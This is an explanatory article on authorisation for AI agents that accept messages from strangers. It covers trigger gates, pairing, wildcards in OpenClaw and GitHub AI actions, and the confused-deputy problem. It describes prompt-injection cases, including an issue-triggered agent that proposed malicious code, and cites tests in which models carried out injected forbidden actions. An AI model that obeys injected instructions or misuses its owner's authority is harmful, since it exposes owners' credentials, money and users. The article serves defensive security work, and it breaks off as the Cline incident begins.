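# Access control and authorisation for AI agents that accept input from untrusted users

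## How a stranger's message becomes an action

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions as well as words. The program gives the model a list of tools, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing code, and runs the ones the model's output calls for. Strangers can now write to many agents through chat channels, public code repositories and customer help desks. Once started, such an agent uses its owner's passwords and permissions, no matter who wrote the message. Access control for AI agents is the set of checks that determine who may start the agent, whose text it may follow and what it may then do.

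Most of the vocabulary is decades older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. For agents, a principal is a person, program or bot account on whose behalf a request arrives, such as a stranger who reports a bug to a software project, or the project's maintainer. *Authentication* establishes which principal sent a request, for example by checking a password. *Authorisation* decides whether to allow that principal's request. For example, the stranger may comment on the bug but may not change the code. *Access control* is the mechanism that enforces these decisions, such as a server that rejects the stranger's attempt to upload a change. *Delegated authority* is the set of credentials, tools and permissions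 that an agent uses on its owner's behalf, such as a token (a string that works like a password) that lets the agent upload changes to the maintainer's project.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes authentication, authorisation and access control because each corresponds to a different failure. An agent can present a valid token and still not be authorised to do what someone has just asked of it.

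### A message to a chat assistant

OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging apps. When someone sends it a direct message on WhatsApp, a channel adapter, the code that handles one messaging app, receives the message first. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the adapter converts the message into a standard record of the sender, body, attachments and some channel details, and transcribes any voice notes before the model receives the message.

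The next step is the *trigger gate*, a check that runs before the model and determines whether this sender's message may start the agent. The owner might have listed the permitted senders or opened the assistant to everyone.

If the message passes, the software assigns it to a session, which is a conversation with its own stored history. OpenClaw's *Messages* explains that direct chats go to the agent's main session and each group gets its own. A message that arrives while the agent is working joins the work in progress, unless the owner has chosen another setting.

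The software then assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives for a run. It includes the new message, the owner's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. In a group chat, it can also include messages posted since the agent's last reply that did not trigger a run. OpenClaw labels this history, and any quoted or forwarded text, as untrusted. The model can therefore receive text from people the gate did not admit.

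The model uses the context to produce either a reply or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, a call to an email tool might supply a recipient and a body. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to produce its next output. This cycle can repeat many times before anyone reads a reply.

The tool runs with the owner's authority. An OpenClaw assistant can run any command on the owner's computer, read and write files, and send messages through any channel it has. By default, commands on the host machine run without an approval prompt. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this default as intentional for a single trusted operator, but it seems harder to justify when strangers can message the bot.

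### An issue on a public repository

GitHub is a website where people keep the code of software projects, each in its own *repository*. On a public repository, anyone with an account can normally read the files, open an *issue* (a written bug report or request) and propose a change, called a *pull request*. Only accounts with *write access* can change the project's own files, for example by merging a pull request. Programs operate some accounts, called *bot accounts*, typically to propose updates to outdated components. A program that a stranger has registered may also be able to open issues and comment on a public repository, so a maintainer learns little from the label "bot" about who controls the account.

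A *workflow* is a file in the repository that lists jobs to run when some event happens. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists one event for issues and another for comments on them. The issues event covers opening, editing, labelling and more than a dozen other activities, all of which start the workflow unless the owner narrows the list. For both events, GitHub requires the workflow file to be on the repository's default branch, the main copy of the project. A stranger who opens an issue therefore cannot supply the workflow, but does control the issue's text and when the workflow starts.

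When the event fires, GitHub runs the jobs on a *runner*, usually a temporary virtual machine. The runner may receive an access token for the repository, cloud credentials, and keys for other companies' services. This access wasn't a great worry while workflows ran fixed scripts that tested code or attached labels, but it matters more when the job is an agent. With Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, when someone mentions @claude in a comment, the agent can analyse the code, write a change and upload it. An owner can also have it run automatically on any GitHub event. According to Anthropic's set-up instructions, the accompanying app requires permission to read and write the repository's files, issues and pull requests. The agent therefore has far more authority than a passing commenter.

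From there the sequence matches the one in chat. The issue's text enters the prompt, the model's output names a tool, and the tool runs where the secrets are. In 2026 Microsoft found this pattern in several vendors' products and reported one case in which a stranger had exploited it. A copy of a large open-source documentation project ran an agent whenever any user opened an issue. The agent could search the repository, read its files and open a pull request with its own changes. Someone filed an issue that looked like a feature request, and the agent responded by proposing a change that added malicious code to a documentation page.

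Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test what worked. The code would have reached readers only if a maintainer, or some automatic process, had merged the proposal. A stranger can also propose a bad change to a public project without an agent, so the only advantage here was that the proposal came from the project's own automation, which a busy reviewer may trust more than an unknown account. Still, the workflow had effectively no trigger gate, and nothing between the model and the pull request tool checked what the person who opened the issue was allowed to do, which left human review as the only check.

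### Prompt injection

The documentation case is an example of *prompt injection*, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone who had no authority to give them. In the direct form, the sender gives the instructions themselves, as when a customer tells a shop's assistant to apply the staff discount and it does.

In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in something the agent reads while working for somebody else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter is entitled to start the run, so a check on the sender correctly passes, but the model still reads the candidate's text. Surapani and colleagues point to the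 same problem with tools in general. An agent needs permission to read an email inbox, but anybody can leave text there for it.

### The confused deputy

Security people call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The events happened about eleven years before the paper, and Hardy called the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. Tymshare's staff had given it a licence to write to any file in the system directory where it was stored, so that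 it could write the statistics file.

The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the request came from the compiler, which had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Nobody had forged an identity or broken a password. The code that wrote debugging output to a file named by the customer was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some people had legitimate access there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but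 other files were sensitive too, and each new one would mean changing the compiler again.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to state which one it was using. It needed its own licence to write the statistics and only the customer's permissions to write the debugging output, but the operating system applied the licence to both. Tymshare first let programs switch between two authorities, which would have protected the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two.

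Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and permit its use. The customer would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

An agent that takes requests from many people has the same problem as the compiler, but it acts for more people. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the case of an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salary. In the paper's notation, **R** is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. **R** includes (agent, HR database), because the agent needs the database for administrative work, but not (employee, HR database). If the program runs the query with the agent's permissions, the employee gets the salaries, even though the system has correctly authenticated the employee.

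An agent is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote statistics in one piece of code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each. In an agent, the owner's instructions, the requester's message and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one run of text. David C argues that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed but language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should limit the damage instead of hoping for a cure. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

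This argument applies only to the model, not to the program around it. That program is ordinary code that received the message and recorded the sender's name. It can attach the name to every tool call and refuse the salary query based on the employee's own permissions, whatever the model outputs. Hardy's idea that permission should travel with the request is still usable in that program.

### Where a check can sit

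The sequence has four places for a check: the sender, the text, the model and the action. OpenClaw recommends prioritising its own controls on identity first, then those on what the bot can do, and those on the model last. Its reason is that in most failures, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

The trigger gate checks who sent a message. It is ordinary code, so clever wording does not affect it. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of *fail-safe defaults*, that a system should refuse whatever no rule allows, applies directly. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an owner forgets to admit a colleague, the colleague complains the same day, whereas an owner who tries to list everyone unwelcome may never hear about the person they missed. The gate cannot distinguish between people once it has admitted them. In OpenClaw, everyone who can message a tool-enabled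 agent shares all of its delegated authority.

A text check looks for hostile instructions, removes them, or marks outside material as data. David C thinks marking can make injection harder, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always rephrase. Database queries can be protected by cleanly separating commands from data, but prompts don't allow that separation.

The model itself is a partial check, because its instructions and training may lead it to refuse a forbidden action. How often it refuses varies widely by model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models on injected text that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high volumes of traffic, attempted the action 60% of the time on average. The 15 flagship models averaged 19%, though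 some of them also did badly. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, so these are not rates of real breaches, but 19% is still a high failure rate for a system that protects a bank account.

The last place to check a call is between the model's output and the tool, where code can compare the tool, the arguments and the requester with rules the owner wrote. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation* requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Mellafe Zuvic examined three widely used toolkits (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments) and found that all of them let a developer limit which tools the model can call, but none checked by default whether a particular call was allowed. They may confirm that a payout names an account in the right format, but they leave it to the developer to check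 whether the money should go to that account. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's normal route carried out a call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, while a checker with a list of approved accounts refused the same call.

The third rule, *least privilege*, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. It limits the harm when all four checks fail. An agent that only sorts bug reports needs permission to edit issues, but not to change files. If its runner holds no other secrets, a stranger who takes it over completely can do little more than deface bug reports.

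## Deciding who may start the agent

A trigger gate runs before the model, so it can use little besides the sender's account and the place where the message appeared. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which accounts and places to trust. The owner of a chat assistant usually builds that list by hand. A code repository already has a list, because the project has had to choose who may change its files.

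### Direct messages in OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs as one long-lived program, the *gateway*, which connects to the owner's messaging apps, holds the settings and starts the agent. For each app, the owner picks one of four policies for direct messages, which OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* names `pairing`, `allowlist`, `open` and `disabled`. Under `disabled`, the gateway ignores every direct message. Under `allowlist`, it blocks everyone the owner has not listed. Under `open`, it admits anyone, but only if the owner has also added the wildcard `"*"`, which matches every sender, to the list of permitted senders. If an existing configuration has `open` but lists particular people, only those people get in, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing*.

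Pairing is the default. When an unknown person writes to the assistant, the gateway replies with an eight-character code, and the agent processes nothing from that sender until the owner approves the request. The code leaves out 0, O, 1 and I because people confuse them, and it expires after an hour. The owner can approve the request by entering the code at the command line, or in the web interface after reviewing the sender's ID. The gateway then adds the sender to its stored list for that messaging account, and the person's later messages go straight through.

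The code lets the owner match a request to a person. A friend can read the code out over the phone, and the owner then knows which pending request is the friend's. An owner who approves a request just because the name is familiar loses most of that benefit. The code doesn't work like a password, and a stranger who guessed one would gain nothing, because only the owner can approve a request.

The gateway keeps at most three pending requests for each messaging account and ignores new ones until one expires or the owner approves one. It also sends each unknown sender a code only about once an hour. These limits stop strangers from flooding the owner with requests, but three strangers can fill the queue, and a genuine new contact who writes while it is full gets no code. People the owner has already approved are unaffected. Dismissing a request doesn't block the sender, who can ask again later.

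Approval normally lets a person send the agent direct messages but doesn't give them access through group chats. In OpenClaw, it can also make them the *command owner*, who may change the configuration, restart the gateway and approve commands before the agent runs them. If no command owner exists, approving someone at the command line automatically gives them that role, while the web interface offers it as a checkbox. The automatic grant suits owners who pair their own phone first, as most people probably do, but if they approve a colleague first, the colleague unexpectedly gets these powers.

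### Group chats

For a group message, the gateway has to consider the group as well as the sender. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the gateway first checks the group policy, which can be `disabled`, `open` or `allowlist` (the default). If the policy is `disabled`, the gateway drops the message. If it is `allowlist`, the gateway checks whether the owner has listed the group and, on apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, the sender. If it is `open`, the gateway skips those lists.

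Once the sender passes the check, the gateway looks for a mention of the assistant. A message without one doesn't start a run unless the owner has turned this requirement off. Several apps treat a reply to the bot as a mention, so checking the sender first prevents an unlisted person from starting a run by replying to the bot.

The defaults are strict, following Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe rule. An empty group list blocks group messages. If the configuration has no section for an app, the gateway uses `allowlist` for that app's groups, even when the owner has set a looser general default.

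OpenClaw advises owners to judge a group by its members. A private room of family or colleagues can reasonably be `open`. For a room that strangers can join, it recommends keeping either a list of allowed senders or a requirement that messages mention the assistant. The sender list is the much stronger control, because anyone in the room can type the assistant's name. A mention requirement prevents accidental and noisy runs but does not stop a stranger who wants to start one.

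IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, has criticised OpenClaw for lacking fine-grained permissions for individual users and for often trusting whatever arrives from a connected channel. That description doesn't fit OpenClaw's November 2026 rules well, because they block groups by default, let the owner list senders, and can give different senders in the same group different tools. IMDA's warning that the assistant may take instructions from any participant still applies to groups the owner has set to `open`.

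### Commands have their own rules

Some messages, such as `/restart`, are commands to the gateway, not requests to the model. They begin with a slash, and OpenClaw authorises them separately. OpenClaw's *Configuration — chat commands* describes a list of people who may use commands. If the owner fills in this list, the gateway uses only that list. If the owner leaves it out, the gateway uses the chat rules, so anyone allowed to talk to the assistant can also give it ordinary commands.

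Because of the fallback, an owner who puts "*" on a channel's sender list also opens that channel's commands to everyone, perhaps without having looked at the command settings. OpenClaw warns that an empty channel list does the same. An owner could easily expect the opposite, because an empty group list blocks messages.

The most powerful commands depend on a separate list of command owners, which the chat lists are not supposed to affect. Before version 2026.4.21, however, a chat wildcard could make any sender count as a command owner if the owner list was missing, according to GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026). Several risky commands, including those that edit the configuration, manage plugins or run a shell command directly, are also off until the owner turns them on. Command owners must still pass the ordinary rules for direct messages and groups.

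### Why direct messages share a session

By default, OpenClaw puts every direct message into one continuing conversation, whichever app it came from and whoever sent it. *The main session* explains that OpenClaw is meant to be a personal agent, so its owner can ask something on a phone and follow up from a laptop, and the model will still have the conversation history.

This works well until the owner approves a second person. That person's messages then join the same conversation, and when the model answers them, its context may contain what the owner wrote earlier. The owner can change a setting to give each sender on each app a separate session, which also turns off the agent's recall of other conversations unless the owner asks for it. OpenClaw's security audit command recommends this change when it detects several people sending direct messages. Making the change part of approving the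 second person would be safer, because the risk begins then.

Separate sessions control what the program puts in the model's context, but not everything the agent can look up. By default, an OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what it can reach, can list and read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. A person with a private session could therefore ask the agent to fetch someone else's. OpenClaw has settings that narrow this access, and describes the default as consistent with having one trust boundary per gateway.

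### One trust boundary per gateway

A *trust boundary* is a line around people and programs that a system doesn't try to protect from one another. OpenClaw supports one per gateway, containing either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. This limit rests on the premise that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its delegated authority.

Suppose an owner has connected the assistant to a work mailbox and left it able to run commands on a laptop. The owner approves a colleague, meaning only to let them ask about meeting times. The gateway records that the colleague may send direct messages, but the pairing record doesn't limit what they can ask for. The colleague can now request anything the agent can do, including reading the mailbox or running a command. The model might refuse some requests, but OpenClaw tells owners to assume that people can manipulate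 the model. Before approving someone, it is therefore useful for the owner to consider whether they would let that person use the mailbox and laptop directly.

If the answer is no, OpenClaw recommends running a separate gateway for that person or group, preferably under a separate operating-system user or on a separate machine. The operating system then keeps the two agents' files apart, and a person who manipulates one agent can reach only what that agent can access. The gateways also need separate credentials, because two gateways with the same mailbox password still give both groups access to the mailbox.

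OpenClaw applies this premise to vulnerability reports too. It closes without action any report that assumes hostile users share one gateway, and any report of prompt injection that doesn't also bypass a policy, a login check or a sandbox. These rules fairly reflect what the software is for, but they leave much of the responsibility for security to owners who haven't read them.

The model suits a household or a small company with a few teams. It is much harder to apply to a shop's help desk, where thousands of customers have no reason to trust one another. OpenClaw recommends one isolated gateway for each user or organisation that an operator hosts, which is practical for paying business clients but hardly for every customer with a question about a parcel. A help desk that used one agent for all its customers would have to limit it to tools that are safe to offer to any of them.

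### A hosted agent in the workplace

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace messaging service Slack, is instead paired with a whole company workspace. An owner of the company's Claude account gets a code in Slack and enters it on a set-up page. Anthropic says that once the owner launches the service, everyone in a channel that Claude has joined can use it immediately. By default, they don't need a Claude account. Access therefore depends on whom the company has already let into its Slack.

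An owner can restrict who may start Claude with one switch. On the Team plan, the switch limits access to people with accounts in the company's Claude organisation, although it doesn't always do so in channels shared with another company. On the Enterprise plan, it limits access to people whose role permits it. Every built-in role grants access, and a person in several groups keeps access if any of their roles grants it. To exclude a colleague, an administrator has to put that person on a custom role without the permission and check that no other role grants it.

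The switch applies only to people, so Claude can still reply when an app, bot or automated Slack workflow mentions it in a post, except in channels shared with another company. Administrators who rely on the switch should therefore check which bots post in each channel and where their text comes from. They also cannot list the permitted people for a single channel, according to Anthropic, whereas OpenClaw's sender lists can do this for a group.

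Anthropic is stricter about outsiders. By default, Claude doesn't answer in any channel that includes a Slack guest, such as a contractor, or that is shared with another company. An administrator can allow it, but Claude then loses the connections, code repositories and instructions that the channel would otherwise inherit from the rest of the company, and keeps only those attached to the channel itself. A guest can ask Claude for things but can't approve a tool request. These rules are changing quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* still ruled out channels shared with another company, with no setting to allow them.

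Once Claude accepts a request in a channel, it uses accounts that an administrator set up for that channel, not the requester's. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that no one person's permissions are the natural choice in a channel, because several people may be steering the same work and the agent may continue after they have all logged off. A member who can't open a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings grant Claude access.

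This is close to OpenClaw's premise, except that the boundary is the channel instead of the gateway. Anthropic suggests limiting a channel's access to what its least-privileged member should have. In a public channel, which colleagues can usually join without an invitation, that may well mean the least-privileged person in the company. In the same article, Anthropic advises companies to give Claude generous access from the start and reduce it later, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

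By contrast, when someone who has connected a Claude account sends Claude a direct message, the agent uses that person's own account and connections, so one employee's private request doesn't run with another's access.

### Who may start an agent on a repository

Repository owners can use GitHub's permission levels to decide who may start an agent. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* recommends the write role for people who actively contribute code, with the maintain and admin roles above it. Someone with write access can already change the project's files, so letting them start an agent that changes files gives them little additional access. The argument is weaker if the agent also holds credentials that contributors can't otherwise use, such as a key to the company's cloud account.

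Two checks can apply, one before the job starts and one while it runs. When an event occurs, such as a new comment, GitHub first evaluates any condition set on the job. If the condition is false, GitHub skips the job without assigning a machine to it. Otherwise, a machine runs the job's steps in order. One of these steps may be an *action*, a packaged program that many projects reuse, and some AI actions check who triggered the workflow before they start the model. By then the earlier steps have already run, including any that logged in to a cloud service.

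Anthropic's claude-code-action and OpenAI's codex-action both have a built-in check on who may start the agent. Anthropic's *Security* gives the rules for claude-code-action as of November 2025, and OpenAI's *Security* gives those for codex-action. GitHub Agentic Workflows entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), and Copilot Academy's *Agentic Workflows Developer Guide* lists its default roles. Google's run-gemini-cli has no such check, according to *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a review by the cloud security company Wiz.

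| Tool | Who may start it by default | Settings that change this |
|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | People with write access, and no bots | `allowed_bots` admits chosen bots or all of them; `allowed_non_write_users` admits people without write access |
| codex-action | People with write access | `allow-users` adds people and accepts "*"; `allow-bots` adds GitHub's own trusted bots; `allow-bot-users` adds other bots by name, with no wildcard |
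| GitHub Agentic Workflows | People with the write, maintain or admin role | `on.roles` sets the list of roles |
| run-gemini-cli | Anyone who can cause the event | None built in; the workflow's author has to write a condition |

Anthropic calls `allowed_non_write_users` risky and says to use it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that labels issues. OpenAI warns that if a project sets `allow-users` to "*", strangers can give the agent their own work and the project pays for it through its API key, even if the agent can do no damage. Its example is a project unrelated to cryptocurrency that suddenly receives many issues asking about Bitcoin mining. Wiz found a separate problem with the bot settings, which could lead both actions to treat an outsider's bot as trusted.

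If an action does not check who triggered it, the risk depends partly on the type of event that starts it. GitHub withholds the project's secrets from an ordinary pull-request run when the pull request comes from a *fork* (a person's own copy of the project). It does not withhold them from runs started by new issues or comments, so a job started by a stranger's issue may have access to the secrets.

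Wiz suggests fixing this by checking the *author association*, a label GitHub attaches to each comment showing the author's relationship to the project. The sample condition starts the job only if the author owns the repository, belongs to the organisation that owns it, or is an invited collaborator. This excludes outsiders, but it is looser than checking for write access, because an organisation can give all its members only read access by default, and they would still pass. The sample covers only comments, so a workflow that also starts on new issues needs another condition for the issue's author.

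### Built-in checks and hand-written ones

Wiz describes the missing checks as a design choice, not a bug, but notes that the choice shifts responsibility to users who may not understand the security implications. The choice is defensible because projects differ in whom they trust. For example, a write-access check would block newcomers from using an agent meant to greet them and sort their bug reports. A project can write a condition for that workflow that is as broad or narrow as the job needs, and GitHub evaluates it before any machine starts.

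A missing hand-written condition is easy to overlook, because a maintainer who tests a new workflow has write access and the agent starts either way. A built-in check keeps outsiders out even if nobody has configured it. The vendor can also fix a fault once for everyone who updates, as OpenAI did when it changed how codex-action recognises bots after Wiz's report. A hand-written condition copied into hundreds of projects has to be fixed separately in each. But a flaw in the vendor's check exposes all its users at once.

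Wiz recommends that developers of actions build in a write-access check by default and log a warning when a project chooses a dangerous setting. That seems right for any agent that can change files or use secrets. It matters less for an action such as GitHub's ai-inference, which by default could neither write files nor run shell commands when Wiz reviewed it. A project can also add its own condition to stop unwanted jobs early and keep the built-in check in case somebody later deletes that condition.

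### Approving a run

A project can let strangers submit tasks while a trusted person decides when the agent does them. On GitHub, projects commonly do this with a workflow that starts when someone adds a particular label to an issue. A stranger opens the issue, a maintainer reads it and adds the label, and the agent runs. The built-in check treats the maintainer as the caller, so it allows the run.

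A maintainer who approves a run by adding a label may not have seen everything the agent will read. GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays a pull request's description, but the model can still read them. OpenAI makes this point about codex-action and warns projects that rely on manual approval to keep considering untrusted input. The person who opened an issue can also normally edit it after approval, so the agent may read different text from the maintainer unless the workflow uses the text as it stood when the label was added.

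GitHub Agentic Workflows has two related features. One holds a job until a designated person approves it. The other, which a project has to turn on, approves content instead of runs. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* explains that when a maintainer reacts to an outsider's contribution with a thumbs-up or a heart, the agent may then read material that a filter would otherwise have blocked. This is quick, but it makes a casual gesture a security decision. A maintainer who reacts to encourage the author of a bug report might not think about text hidden in it.

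All of these take people's attention. If a maintainer has to read each of two hundred issues a week before an agent may sort it, much of the time the agent would save is lost. People who approve many routine requests are also likely to start approving them without reading. Pairing requires only one approval per person, which works when the same few people keep coming back. It is a poor fit for a public project, where many people write once and never return, and OpenClaw's limit of three pending requests would leave most of them without a code.

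Requiring approval for each run makes most sense when runs are rare and a bad one would do serious damage, as with an agent that writes code and opens pull requests. An agent that can only sort and label issues can run automatically. A project that wants both can split the work into two jobs. One runs automatically on issues from anyone and can only add labels, while the other can change code but waits for a maintainer's approval. The first job's labels must not be able to start the second job, or strangers could bypass the maintainer.

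## Whether a rule that admits everyone is an access control

OpenClaw, claude-code-action and codex-action all let an owner enter "*" in place of a list of permitted people. Owners can have good reasons to do this. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers is useless if strangers can't start it. But someone who sees a setting with a name like `allowed_non_write_users` in the configuration could easily assume that it restricts who can start the agent.

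### A test for admission rules

To judge a rule, an owner has to know whom it should keep out, which depends on the action. Let *P* be everyone able to send the agent a message, *A* the people the rule admits, and *T* the people in *P* whom the owner doesn't trust with a particular action. The rule protects that action only if nobody belongs to both *A* and *T*:

*A* ∩ *T* = ∅

With "*", *A* equals *P*. Everyone in *T* can send a message, so the rule admits them all. It can meet the condition only if *T* is empty, meaning that the owner would trust every possible sender with the action.

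For example, a shop lets anyone ask its assistant about opening hours, so *T* is empty for that action and "*" does no harm. For refunds, *T* includes every customer who might claim money the shop doesn't owe them, so "*" fails.

A rule can also refuse almost everyone and still fail. If it turns away 99% of senders, but the other 1% includes someone who would steal the company's publishing key, it doesn't protect the key. This often happens when a rule admits a class that is easy to join, such as everyone with a free account, because a stranger refused today can register and be admitted tomorrow. An owner applying the test should therefore count in *A* anyone who could join with less money and effort than the action would be worth to them. A short list of colleagues can still pass this test.

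### Classes that anyone can join

Amazon S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), provides a well-documented example of a class of users that looked restricted and wasn't. S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, which an owner can share through an *access control list* that grants permissions to particular AWS accounts or to predefined groups. One group is called Authenticated Users, which an owner could easily take to mean the users in their own company. AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* explains that the group contains every AWS account, and warns that a grant to it admits any authenticated AWS user "in the world". The group excludes anonymous requests, which a separate All Users group accepts.

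AWS ignores this difference when it decides whether a bucket is public. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* counts a list as public if it grants any permission to either group. Bucket policies have largely replaced these lists, and S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as a particular account or network. A pattern that matches every private network on AWS doesn't qualify, and neither does a very broad range of internet addresses. The broadest acceptable range of ordinary IPv4 addresses is a "/8", which covers about 16.8 million addresses.

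S3 treats a whole policy as public if any part of it grants access to the public, even if the policy also names two trusted parties. The same approach would work well for agents. An owner would assume that a rule admits the public until they could point to the fixed list or organisation that limits it.

The other example is Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines. Administrators grant permissions by attaching a role, a set of permitted actions, to a user or group. Kubernetes puts everyone who has logged in into a group named `system:authenticated`. On GKE, this includes anyone with a Google account. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* says that in practice this group "isn't meaningfully different" from the group for people who haven't logged in, because anyone can create a Google account.

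In January 2024, the cloud security company Orca Security reported that it had scanned about 250,000 clusters and found 1,300 where someone had attached extra roles to this group. In 108 of those, anyone with a Google account could control the cluster, list all its secrets, or change or delete resources throughout it. Orca thinks many administrators believed the group contained only identities they knew, partly because the equivalent groups on Amazon's and Microsoft's services are limited in that way.

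Google regards the group's membership as intended and the roles as the customer's responsibility, but it has restricted which roles administrators can give the group. GKE versions from 1.28 onwards block the most powerful role, and newer versions offer an option to disable other roles that administrators have added. Google still admits everyone to the group, and some default roles let all members read basic information about the cluster.

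Both mistakes involved a rule without a "*". A scanner that checks only for that character, as sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* does for AI actions, would therefore miss the equivalent mistake in an agent.

### The argument against the wildcard

The argument that "*" isn't an access control has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An access control must refuse someone.
2. "*" refuses no one.
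3. Therefore "*" is not an access control.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since access control means allowing some requests and refusing others. A control need not have refused anyone yet, though. If only five colleagues have ever written to a bot, a rule that admits only those five has refused nobody, but it would refuse a stranger.

Premise 2 is true only of the senders a wildcard covers. In claude-code-action, "*" in the `allowed_bots` setting admits every bot, but people still need write access. A sender on GitHub also needs an account, and the messaging app determines who can message an OpenClaw assistant. These limits make *P* smaller, but they would be the same if the owner deleted the setting that contains the wildcard from the software.

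The argument therefore succeeds, but its conclusion is narrow. The setting is an access control because it can be set to refuse people, but setting it to "*" turns the control off for everyone the wildcard covers. Vazquez-Elsayed's *Claude Code Action Hijack* (2026) compares this to `chmod 777`, the Unix command that sets a file's permissions so that every user of the computer can read, change and run it.

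### The wildcard as a deliberate choice

One possible defence of the wildcard is that the owner had to type it. OpenClaw's rule that `open` also needs a "*" makes it hard to open direct messages to everyone by accident. A change to claude-code-action proposed in January 2026 went further. It would have made the action fail when `allowed_non_write_users` was "*", unless the workflow also set a separate flag acknowledging the risk. Claude, the proposal's listed author, described the existing behaviour as a low-severity authorisation bypass.

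The project had apparently not adopted the flag by June 2026, since Anthropic's security documentation for the action from that month doesn't mention it. The documentation says the setting "bypasses the primary security mechanism of this action". In February, *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) added a job to Anthropic's repository that comments on any pull request that introduces or changes the setting in a workflow file. The comment asks the author to make sure they really need the setting.

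These measures protect owners from their own mistakes. They don't stop a stranger, who gets in whether or not the owner meant to admit them. They can still be worth having, because an owner who sets a wildcard deliberately knows that the agent is public and is more likely to limit what it can do than one who sets it by accident.

A "*" in a configuration file is also weak evidence that anyone considered it, because people copy these files. In June 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, published several weaknesses in claude-code-action. One was that Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues contained the wildcard. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's documentation already called the setting risky. Vazquez-Elsayed writes that other projects copied the example. Those projects may have the wildcard only because the example did.

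Even a deliberately chosen wildcard can grant more access than the owner intended. *CVE-2026-44991* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an example in OpenClaw. Before the repair, a chat wildcard also let any sender run commands reserved for command owners if the owner list was missing. In terms of the test, the owner had chosen to make *A* equal to *P* only for chatting, but the program also made them equal for owner commands.

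OSV rates the flaw low, at 2.3 out of 10. It affected only owners with that combination of settings, and the rating is based on limited damage. An owner who had turned on configuration editing for a public bot might reasonably have been more worried. Updating OpenClaw fixes the flaw, and listing command owners explicitly avoids the combination of settings that exposed it. A safer design would treat a missing owner list as an empty one, following Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe rule.

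### Tracing and banning

A rule that admits any signed-in account at least lets the owner see which account sent a request, limit how often that account writes and ban it. This helps against spam and against people who use the agent for their own work at the owner's expense.

Requiring an account does much less to protect a serious action. To deter someone, the account has to be traceable to a person, or a ban has to set them back more than opening a new account would. Orca found that GKE's audit logs identified an outside user by a 21-digit number instead of an email address, and only Google could match the number to an account. Even with the address, the administrator might have learned only that someone had just registered a free Gmail account.

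Tracing also happens after the action. If a stranger makes an agent put the wrong label on a bug report, a maintainer can correct the label and ban the account, but banning a stranger who has copied a publishing key doesn't take the key away from them.

### Other limits, and the Cline incident

Many owners would say that the trigger gate is only one check, and that a run anyone can start may still have few permissions. This is a better defence, but it depends on how well the owner knows what the run can reach. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant for code editors, had restricted the project's agent in some respects but still left a route to its publishing credentials.

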